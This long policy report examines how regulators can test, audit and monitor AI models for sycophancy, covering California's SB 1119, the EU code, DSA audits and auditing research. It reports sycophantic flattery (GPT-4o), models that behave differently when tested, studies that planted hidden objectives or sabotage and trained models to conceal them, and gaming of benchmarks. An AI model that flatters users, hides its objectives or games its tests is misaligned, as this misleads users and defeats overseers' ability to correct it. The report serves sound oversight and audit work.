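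A clean result can also be misleading. An assistant that fails once in 100 conversations has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company that reports no failures in 300 has shown only that the true rate is probably below about 1 per cent. A service with a million conversations a day could still have 10,000 failures daily. That may be tolerable if the failures are unwarranted praise, but it clearly is not if they encourage self-harm. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

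The regulator also has to limit repeat attempts. If a poor assistant has a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Sycophancy rates varied by 3 to 5 points between reruns of the same FIGS scenarios, so chance does affect results. A company should have to register each test before running it and report every result.

A rule that compares each update with the previous version also needs a fixed limit. If each update is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before, ten acceptable updates can add up to a bad assistant.

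### What California requires before release

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 1119 requires an operator that admits children to perform and document a "comprehensive risk assessment" before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy, the assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each "covered harm" and describe the method. If the operator relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" any child safety risk it identified.

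The law requires an assessment but doesn't require the assistant to pass a test. It sets no failure rate, sample size or grader, and the operator does not have to send the assessment to anyone before release. An operator could find a serious risk, add a safeguard and launch without proving that the safeguard works. Larger operators later face independent audits, which must document any testing of the safeguard.

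The assessment may also leave out flattery. The harms to children it covers are foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Praising a wrong answer in maths doesn't fall under any of these. A separate clause requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", but it doesn't require a test.

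That clause closely resembles the FIGS rule on proportionate praise and blame, so a prosecutor could use the benchmark's method to show what "disproportionate" means. The clause does not obviously cover the most common failure in FIGS, in which an assistant abandons a correct answer because a child keeps insisting.

A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over violations of the conduct rules, including the one on flattery. Only prosecutors can enforce the duty to assess risks, and they may not know that anything is missing if they don't have the assessment.

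In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked developers and companion app companies to test models for harmful sycophantic outputs and to commit publicly to publishing the results before releasing the models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). SB 1119 itself requires only a public child safety policy, which describes the operator's protections in general terms and need not include test results.

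### Which changes require a new test

SB 1119, as GovBuddy reproduces it, defines a substantial modification to a chatbot as a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The quoted words probably apply to all three, so a new version would count only if the change is material, but they could be read as applying only to other updates. The definition is also circular in practice, because an operator often cannot know whether an update materially changes performance until it has tested the update.

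The table applies the definition to changes that could affect an assistant's objective or its flattery. No court has interpreted it yet.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Almost certainly | Full test |
| New reward, such as thumbs-up clicks | Yes, if behaviour changes materially | Full test on the same scenarios as the previous version |
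| Memory switched on | Probably, because the assistant can do something new | Tests that span several conversations |
| Reworded system prompt | Depends on its effect | Short test, then a full one if the score moves |
| Return to an earlier version | Unclear | Reuse the earlier results |

Even rewording a system prompt deserves close attention. In FIGS, a prompt alone cut Gemini's sycophancy failures by 57 points, and a careless edit could presumably increase them by as much.

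When OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic, the company changed the system prompt overnight and then restored the previous version of the model. The statute contains no explicit exception for such urgent corrections. An operator could argue that an earlier version it has already assessed is not new, but a hurried change to the prompt might need its own assessment. Legislators should let operators make urgent fixes immediately and require the test within a few days.

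An operator can also miss a change. If a developer updates a licensed model without notice, the companion app built on it may behave differently even though the operator changed nothing. The operator's contract should fix the model version or require notice before each update.

### Industry's objections and the legislature's replies

The bill originally required an assessment every year. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition of trade associations, called the annual, product-specific assessments too prescriptive. The coalition asked how a company could include data from actual use in an assessment of a product nobody had used yet. It also argued that the duty to mitigate "any child safety risk" effectively required operators to foresee and prevent all future harms.

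The legislature conceded much of this. The annual cycle was still in the bill at the Assembly committee's hearing on 1 July, but it is not in the final text. The legislature amended the bill again on 17 and 28 August (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). Operators no longer have to include data from actual use. They can cover comparable chatbots with one assessment, or reuse one they prepared for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar.

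Tying the duty to releases is better for catching misspecification than tying it to fixed dates, because new rewards arrive with updates. But a chatbot that never changes substantially now never needs another assessment, even if its users change or researchers discover a new problem. A chatbot already on the market before July 2027 may never need one at all. The legislature could have kept a periodic check as a backstop, which would have been a good place to use the data from actual use.

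The coalition also feared that compulsory publication would discourage candid analysis, since plaintiffs could quote a company's own worries in court. The final text lets operators keep the assessment private. Giving up publication for candour seems reasonable if a regulator can read the assessment, but SB 1119 gives regulators no routine way to do so.

The legislature conceded less on psychological harm. The coalition complained that children differ too much in age and resilience for anyone to say what would severely harm "a reasonable child", but the legislature kept the phrase. A company can address part of this objection by testing with simulated users of several ages. However, the final version does not require it to consider differences between age groups, as the earlier version would have.

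The companies' most plausible objection was to the definition of sycophancy. In July the bill defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The coalition called the term pejorative and subjective, and the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said the ban was too vague to follow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that the bill's author clarify the definition, and the final text refers to disproportionate praise instead. This makes the rule easier to test, because a tester can look for such praise in a transcript but would have needed the company's data to measure the effect on engagement. The change also removes the rule's only reference to what the assistant optimises for.

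The free-speech question received less scrutiny. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) examined the bill's notices and advertising limits under the First Amendment, but not its restriction on sycophantic replies. Staff of the Assembly committee argued more broadly that the state may restrict what an AI produces when it operates on its own, but acknowledged that courts have only begun to consider the question.

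TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that SB 1119 overlapped with a 2025 California chatbot law whose effects nobody had yet measured. The legislature fixed much of the duplication by removing the older law's separate duties towards known minors, but it did not wait for evidence on whether that law worked.

### What the European code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to setting a pass mark. Developers who sign it must evaluate any model with systemic risk before placing it on the European market and report the results to the AI Office. They may proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable under criteria they defined beforehand. Developers still choose the criteria, but they must commit to them and justify them to a regulator, which SB 1119 does not require.

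Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, and specifically mentions influence exerted over many turns of conversation. A developer might test for it by instructing the model to persuade people and measuring how far their opinions shift.

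The manipulation test would not reliably detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model goes along with what people already believe and makes them more certain of it, rather than changing their beliefs. A model could be unpersuasive and still agree with everyone. Developers would therefore have to supplement the test with FIGS-style conversations, which they could add to the evaluations they already run for the code.

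The code also applies to the developer's model, whereas SB 1119 applies to the operator's chatbot. Both evaluations are useful for a companion app that adds memory and a warm persona to a large licensed model, because the developer can examine the rewards but only the operator can test the finished product.

### Passing without improving

Pulipaka and colleagues published their scenarios and judge so that others could repeat the work, but they warn developers not to train on the judge's scores. Such training would turn the benchmark into another reward, and the assistant would learn to satisfy one model's interpretation of ten rules. A regulator can use a public benchmark to explain the standard, but it should use unreleased scenarios to measure compliance.

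Comparing an assistant's results on public and secret scenarios helps to detect training to the test. If it fails 5 per cent of the public scenarios and 20 per cent of equally difficult secret ones, the developer has probably fitted it to the public set. About 75 conversations of each kind are usually enough to detect a gap that large. The regulator has to replace the secret scenarios regularly, because a developer that runs them on its own servers can read them.

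Companies may prefer to submit A/B tests because they already run them with real users. But if the test and the training reward both measure approval, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, the result will favour the flattering version. A/B results are acceptable as supporting evidence only when they include a measure the company did not train on, such as whether users' answers were correct afterwards.

The developer must also test the model in the configuration it intends to release. Otherwise, it could submit the model with a strict system prompt and release it with a friendlier one, or turn memory off only for the test. The certificate should therefore identify the model version, system prompt and memory settings, and any difference in the released product should invalidate it. Even if the two versions are identical, the test may not predict how the released product will behave, because some models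 behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

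## Auditing the assistant and its developer

Even when a test is good, the regulator has to rely on the company that ran it. In an audit, someone independent of the company examines the assistant and its developer against stated criteria and reports the findings. The auditor can repeat the test on the released assistant and ask about things no test covers, such as why the company changed the assistant's reward.

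A compliance audit checks whether the company did what a rule requires, such as writing a risk assessment. A behaviour audit checks how the assistant replies, and an objective audit checks what its training, tuning or ranking rewarded. Marlow, the invented homework assistant that gave pupils' approval a weight of 0.30, could pass a compliance audit if its paperwork was complete, and a behaviour audit if the auditor asked only maths questions. An objective audit would quickly reveal the weight on approval, but most laws that require audits require compliance audits.

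### What each level of access can show

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can show about a mismatch | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts, hold long conversations, vary the system prompt | That the assistant flatters, and when | What training rewarded |
| Model internals | Read or alter the model's internal activity | Which internal features accompany flattery | Whether a reward put them there |
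| Training data and reward models | Score matched replies; read the ratings, rater instructions and weights | Whether the reward favours agreement | Whether anyone intended it |
| Staff and release records | Interview staff; read targets and launch decisions | What the company wanted, and when it knew of a problem | Whether the reward works as staff believe |

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried an outside check in which each ran its own tests on the other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, list sycophancy among the behaviours they chose to test. A rival developer knows what problems to look for and has little reason to overlook them, but it may have a reason to judge too harshly.

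The kinds of access in the last two rows of the table are probably more useful here than access to a model's internals, because they provide the best evidence of the objective and of the operator's wishes. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue more generally that auditors should examine the development process as well as the product. For instance, someone can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the finished model.

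### Finding an objective that researchers planted

Auditors of a real assistant rarely learn whether they missed something, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted the objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, which is closely related to misspecification.

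Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just specific tricks. Finally, they trained it to conceal that aim when questioned.

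Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that pointed to the objective, and tested the model's behaviour in unusual ways. One such test has the model write the user's side of a conversation, which may bring out information that is hidden in its replies as the assistant.

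This is encouraging evidence for giving auditors more access, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The training data also contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. An ordinary flattering assistant's training data would contain only ratings that lean slightly towards praise, which are much harder to spot.

### What automated auditors find

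Human teams are expensive and can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that found seven of ten planted behaviours. Another agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88 per cent of its tests measured what they were meant to.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the problem harder. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and deferring to users who are wrong, and also trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

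| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that prompted the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus summaries of long conversations held in advance | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

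The two kinds of sycophancy needed different detection methods. The agent reliably found flattery through ordinary chat, because the model flattered people in most conversations. It identified deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs with chat, but in 41 of 64 with summaries of long conversations. The summaries came from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool that uses AI agents to converse with a model across many scenarios. Giving way under pressure was also the most common failure in FIGS, so an auditor who relies on short chats would probably miss the kind of sycophancy that matters most.

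Tools for inspecting a model's internals raised the agents' success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, the agents did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The agents often ignored useful tools or followed false leads, and a more capable agent might do better.

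A regulator also could not allow ten guesses, since nine false accusations would seriously harm a company. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did check for false alarms in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. That is a good result, but it covers only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

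### Planted faults and accidental ones

A planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a fault from ordinary training may be more spread out. Their agent was also told that the model had a fault.

An accidental fault is easier to find in other ways. Nobody trained GPT-4o to deny that it flattered people, and users noticed within days. An auditor can also examine a real developer's reward models and launch records, which don't exist for a fault that researchers planted with example conversations.

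The larger difference is that Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded by naming the behaviour, such as deference to users, while a regulator with many complaints already knows the behaviour and needs to find its cause. These experiments show that auditors can often find what a model does, but only Marks and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing whether they can find what the model learned from a reward.

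A clean result from such an audit should reassure a regulator only moderately. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an assistant has a hidden fault. If the audit would find such a fault 58 per cent of the time and never raises false alarms, a clean result reduces the chance to:

0.30 × 0.42 ÷ (0.30 × 0.42 + 0.70) ≈ 15 per cent

On the hardest models in AuditBench, the tools' average success rate was 22.2 per cent. At that rate, a clean audit result would reduce the chance that the assistant has a problem only to about 25 per cent.

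Auditors could also train a copy of the model to report its own objectives. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) proposes this method, which needs neither the original training data nor access to the model's internal activity. The method seems better suited to a model that knowingly conceals something than to one that learned to flatter from its raters, because the second may have no concealed objective to report.

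### What Europe's compulsory audits examined

Under Article 37 of the DSA, every very large platform or search engine must hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The company has to give the auditor access to all relevant data and publish the report. These duties apply to ChatGPT's search function because of ChatGPT's designation.

Nineteen companies published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of them and found little about algorithms. The accounting firm EY, which audited YouTube, declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", partly because algorithms may not work as intended, which Holznagel points out is a reason to examine them. EY did inspect the recommender's code and documentation, and confirmed that its main parameters matched those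 YouTube had published. This check is useful, but it doesn't show whether ranking by those parameters gives users what they want.

The auditors also lacked criteria. EY's contract with Meta left legal interpretation to Meta, so EY often measured Facebook against Facebook's own definitions. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook had defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's feed without profiling did not stay switched on, but EY's report did not mention the problem. Holznagel attributes this omission to EY never having worked out what a real choice of feed would require.

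Auditors skipped some of the most important duties. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their duties to assess and reduce systemic risks where the European Commission was already investigating compliance. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

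X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the exception. It gave opinions on those duties despite an investigation, and criticised X for failing to assess properly how its recommender affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the next round. BDO gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. The DSA allows a company to change auditors, but other auditors have very likely noticed that criticising a client can lose them the work.

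A Commission official quoted in Bertuzzi (2024), *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, considered the first round of Digital Services Act audits largely a success and noted that many companies were already correcting faults. Auditors do sometimes find against their clients. KPMG, which conducts such audits itself, found in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* that duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions in the second round. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, however, Zornetta (2026) examined all nineteen first-round reports and found significant problems even in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data, which should be much easier to check than an assistant's objective.

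### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 1119 requires audits of companion chatbots that admit children. According to the text in GovBuddy, the first audit is due by 1 January 2029 or before the chatbot's public release, whichever is later. Further audits are due every two years. The operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator that overlooks the effect of a new reward would therefore not need an extra audit. Smaller operators are exempt until 2032.

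The auditor reports on whether the operator has set up and followed policies to comply with the act. The operator must provide "all documentation reasonably necessary" for this report, but the act does not mention access to the model or its rewards. An auditor could argue that the reward weights are necessary documentation, because the act requires reasonable measures against disproportionate flattery. The operator could just as easily offer a policy document and test results instead.

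The attorney general receives a summary prepared by the operator and can obtain the full report only "for cause". This arrangement is weak because the operator may have left the evidence that would establish cause out of the summary. The public gets only a high-level summary.

The legislature had considered stronger requirements. In the April version, which the Assembly Judiciary Committee analysed in June, the attorney general would have certified auditors, received full reports every year and written rules on independence and audit procedure by 1 January 2028. None of this is in the final act. The attorney general now only has to set up a way for consumers to submit complaints by that date.

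A separate law, AB 1405, may replace some of SB 1119's audit rules. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 1119 has two versions of its audit section, and the one that applies once AB 1405 takes effect omits the rules on auditors' independence and the lead auditor's signature under penalty of perjury. The legislature presumably expected AB 1405 to cover these. At an earlier stage of that bill, the state agency that would run the registry estimated it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

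Audits under California's SB 813 are voluntary. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. A company may pay one of these organizations market rates for an audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone later sues the company, a court may consider the audit as evidence but cannot treat it as conclusive.

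Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028 for developers that build the most capable models and have more than $500 million in revenue. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. These terms are better than California's, but the audit is narrow. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks, which deal with catastrophic risks. The audit would almost certainly not cover a reward for everyday flattery.

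| Law | Who picks and pays the auditor | Criteria | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 | The platform | The DSA's duties, often as the platform interprets them | The Commission; the public, with redactions |
| California SB 1119 | The operator | Policies and controls for complying with the act | The attorney general and public see summaries; the attorney general can get the full report for cause |
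| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | Methods that the verification organisation submits to the state | No duty to publish; the state sees the organisation's methods |
| California AB 1405 | Does not change who hires the auditor | Standards for auditors | Depends on the law that requires the audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer's compliance with the section on safety frameworks | The public sees a summary; the state can ask for the report |

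In every scheme that involves an audit, the audited company chooses its auditor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that Illinois forbids companies and their auditors from having a financial interest in each other. This rule prevents obvious conflicts of interest, but it would not have made it harder for X to change auditors.

### When companies decide whether they need an audit

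Some mandates produce very few audits. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for racial and sex bias each year and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

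The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided it was exempt, or used no such tool. SB 1119 has a similar weakness because an operator's own risk assessment determines whether a new version needs an extra audit. A legislature could avoid this by requiring companies that claim an exemption to file a short public statement of their reasons.

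### Standards boards and private overseers

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, similar to the bodies that set accounting standards, to address the lack of criteria. They consider fixed standards harmful because AI changes too quickly. For example, a standard written for ChatGPT in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, after OpenAI changed the underlying models and added images. A board could keep revising its methods, and they want it to include people harmed by AI systems as well as companies and auditors.

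The DSA audits support Manheim and colleagues' diagnosis, since the auditors fell back on their clients' definitions when nobody had supplied better ones. To test for flattery, a standards board could specify how to build matched replies and how large a difference in reward counts as a fault. But the industry that a board governs has an incentive to capture it. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that companies have captured standards in the pharmaceutical industry, and they warn of "safety washing", where an audit reassures the public without making anything safer.

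*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license several competing private bodies to oversee AI developers. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing bodies could discover better methods. The bodies would oversee whole companies rather than single models, because models change almost weekly. This would suit an audit of an assistant's objectives, which has to examine how the company makes decisions.

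Developers might choose the most lenient overseer, much as X replaced a critical auditor with a more cautious one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, with the government supervising the private bodies. The legal protection it offers developers in exchange for oversight also fits flattery poorly, because a person who asks for advice and receives praise has not misused the assistant. SB 813 resembles his scheme but omits the legal protection, so companies have less reason to take part, but they also can't gain immunity through a lenient assessment.

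Auditors also need money to be independent of developers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, reports that METR used a model from the same family as the attackers and about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Few auditors could afford that without the company's help. If a regulator assigned auditors and paid them from a fee on all large developers, the auditors would depend less on the companies they examine, but would still need their cooperation.

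### An audit of one claim

Suppose Marlow's owner removes the approval signal in version 3.3 and advertises that the assistant "is not rewarded for agreement". The auditor first has to make this claim precise enough to test. A reasonable version is that, when a pupil is wrong, the combined reward is no higher for agreeing with the pupil than for correcting them.

The auditor then writes 400 pairs of replies to mistaken pupils. In each pair, one reply agrees with the pupil and the other corrects the mistake, and the two are matched for length and warmth so that style cannot affect which scores higher. The developer runs its reward signals on the pairs while the auditor watches. With 400 pairs, the measured share in which the agreeing reply scores higher is accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

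The size of each lead also matters. Suppose the untuned model agreed with mistaken pupils 20 per cent of the time. Under the tuning formula with Marlow's β of 0.05, a lead of 0.01 for agreement would raise that figure to about 23 per cent, and a lead of 0.05 to about 40 per cent. The auditor should set the acceptable lead before seeing any scores.

| Evidence | Test | Supports the claim if | Contradicts the claim if |
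|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings and logs | Compare the signals and weights with the company's written record | They match, and none measures approval | The logs contain approval, perhaps under another name |
| Reward signals | Score the 400 pairs, plus others in which the pupil is right | The reward favours correction only when the pupil is wrong | Agreement with mistaken pupils leads by more than the limit |
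| Ratings behind any reward model | Read the instructions and a sample of judgements about mistaken users | Raters preferred corrections | Raters preferred agreement |
| Versions saved before and after reinforcement learning | Have simulated pupils insist on wrong answers | Agreement does not rise | Agreement rises and the reward scores explain why |
| Release records and interviews | Find out how the company chose between candidate versions | Accuracy decided the choice | The version with the most thumbs-ups won |

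The last row covers a reward that an auditor would miss by looking only at the training settings. If the company trains six candidates and releases the one that pupils like best, it still selects for agreement, even though no training signal measures approval.

If the reward favours correction but agreement still rises during training, the auditor should suspect misgeneralisation or a signal missing from the logs, and report the claim as unproven. If the reward is sound and agreement stays level at 20 per cent, the claim is true, but the assistant still tells one in five mistaken pupils that they are right. The auditor should report that figure too, so that the company can't advertise a sound reward as proof that the tutor is honest.

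If the company refuses access to the reward signals, the auditor can report how often the assistant agreed with mistaken pupils but has no basis for an opinion on the claim. The same problem arises when a tutoring company licenses its model, even if the company wants to cooperate, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence in the first four rows. A single audit of the developer's rewards could serve every company that licenses the model, so each company would need an audit only of its own system prompt, later tuning and release decisions.

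## Monitoring after release, ordering corrections and imposing penalties

An audit describes an assistant as it was when the auditor examined it. A week later the developer may have updated the model, or the operator may have reworded the system prompt or switched on memory. The users can also change. The tutoring company might launch its homework assistant for pupils revising for exams and find, once the holidays begin, that most of the remaining users are lonely teenagers who want someone to talk to. The launch tests covered fractions and essays, so nobody knows how the assistant treats these users.

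A regulator therefore needs ways to notice new faults, get them repaired and make it expensive to ignore them.

### What to monitor

The basic method is to grade a random sample of real conversations. Suppose an operator grades 2,000 a week and usually finds flattery in 10 per cent of them. Chance alone would rarely move the weekly figure by more than 1.3 percentage points, so a rise to 12 per cent after an update would stand out. Random samples are much worse at finding rare and serious failures. If one conversation in 100,000 encourages self-harm, the weekly samples would contain about one such conversation a year. To find the others, the operator has to screen every conversation with software and investigate complaints.

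A sudden jump in complaints can show when a fault began. S9051B requires New York's attorney general to run a website for complaints about chatbots, so she could spot a jump without the company's help. She would probably receive few complaints about chatbots steering users toward sponsored products, because few users notice it.

Some harms, such as dependence on the assistant, do not show in any single conversation. To detect dependence, an operator could track how many users talk to the assistant for hours every day or keep returning after saying they want to stop. It could also ask users whether they see friends less or feel distressed without the assistant. None of these measures is conclusive. For example, someone who uses the assistant heavily may be writing a thesis. The operator also has to avoid using these measures as training rewards, because an assistant trained to lower reported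 dependence might learn to talk users out of admitting it.

Lonely people may use an assistant more whatever it says, so even a good measure of dependence does not show its cause. To test whether an update increased dependence, the operator can keep a randomly chosen group on the earlier version for a few months. With 50,000 people in each group and a dependence rate of around 2 per cent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.2 percentage points. If the rate is 2.0 per cent on the old version and 2.6 per cent on the new one, the update very likely caused the difference.

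Keeping a group of users on the old version through several updates can also reveal gradual decline that might be missed by comparing each version only with the one before it. But the old version may have faults too, so the operator should end the comparison once one version is clearly worse. The operator must also compare the versions on a measure it did not use in training, or it may repeat the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o.

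### Privacy and outside researchers

Monitoring means that a person or program reads what users wrote in confidence, which can be a very large amount of text. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that in lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the attacker's ChatGPT history runs to more than 29,000 messages. OpenAI wants the court to keep the full history sealed, while the provincial government and the school district want only the sensitive parts redacted.

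An operator can monitor conversations less intrusively by having software grade them and keep only the totals, with people reading a small sample. Removing names protects users less than it seems to, because the jobs, illnesses and relatives they describe can still identify them. Users could volunteer their conversations instead, but those most ashamed of depending on the assistant are probably the least likely to do so.

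Monitoring also raises the question of what a company must do about what it finds. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the attacker's account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. It says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them, and it denies that it had a legal duty to warn anyone. If courts hold companies liable only for dangers they notice, companies will have a reason to monitor less. A law could avoid this by requiring monitoring and specifying which findings a company must act on.

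Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers request internal data from a very large platform or search engine by applying to the national regulator where the company is established. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the company's efforts to reduce them. The company then has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets.

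The same article gives regulators a more direct power to order the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, which could include the signals it rewards. For ChatGPT, both powers depend on how far the designation extends beyond search. If it doesn't cover chat, a researcher could study how ChatGPT summarises web pages but might not get data on how it answers someone who has quarrelled with his sister. The Commission has already enforced the article. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including failing to give researchers access to public data.

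### From a fault to a repair

Once monitoring reveals a fault, the company has to limit the harm before it understands the cause. But it should first save the faulty version, its prompts and its reward models, because investigators will need them.

| Step | What the company does | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Tells the regulator what happened, which versions are affected and how many people used them | The law's definition of an incident excludes the fault |
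| Restrict or roll back | Turns off the feature, tightens the system prompt or restores an earlier version | The operator licenses the model and can't restore the old one |
| Find the signal | Scores good and bad replies with each reward; trains a small copy without the suspected signal | Several changes went out together, as with GPT-4o |
| Retrain | Removes, reweights or replaces the signal | The replacement is another poor proxy |
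| Retest | Repeats the failed test on unseen scenarios and checks that support for users has not got worse | The company tests only the behaviour that caused the complaints |

European law is weak on monitoring after release. The AI Act will require companies that sell high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Developers of models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But a serious incident means a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An update that made an assistant slightly more flattering to millions of people would not qualify until someone came to serious harm.

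Reporting rules for assistants could instead use the operator's own measurements. For example, an operator might have to report within three days whenever its assistant's flattery rate rises by more than 2 points. This would reward operators that measure badly, so the regulator would also have to specify the sample.

Rolling back software is easier than recalling most products, because the operator can change everyone's version overnight. It is harder for a tutoring company that uses another developer's model, because the company needs a contract obliging the developer to keep the old version available. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot roll back the copies other people already have.

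### What 42 attorneys general asked for

On 9 December 2025, a group of American Attorneys General (2025) set out their own version of these steps in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the maker of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) reported 42 signatories.

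The letter is unusual among legal documents because the attorneys general identified a reward as a cause of sycophancy. They defined sycophancy as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval. Citing OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, they argued that giving too much influence to human feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks, can make a model sycophantic in ways its developer never intended. They defined their other target, "delusional" output, much less precisely. The term covers anything false or likely to mislead, including human-like replies, so a wrong date would count.

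They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Several concern what happens after release:

- recall a product if the company can't stem dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs
- log incidents and corrections in public, with a response time such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs
- publish the specific changes to training data, fine-tuning and evaluation that follow a fault
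- tell users promptly if they were exposed to potentially harmful outputs
- categorise complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics

Publishing the training changes would help most with misspecification, because outsiders could see which training signal the company blamed for the problem. Notifying users is harder to do well. An update such as GPT-4o's reaches hundreds of millions of people, and a notice to all of them would be easy to ignore. Notifying only users who had discussed medication or a plan to confront someone would be more useful, but the company would have to search everyone's conversations to find those users.

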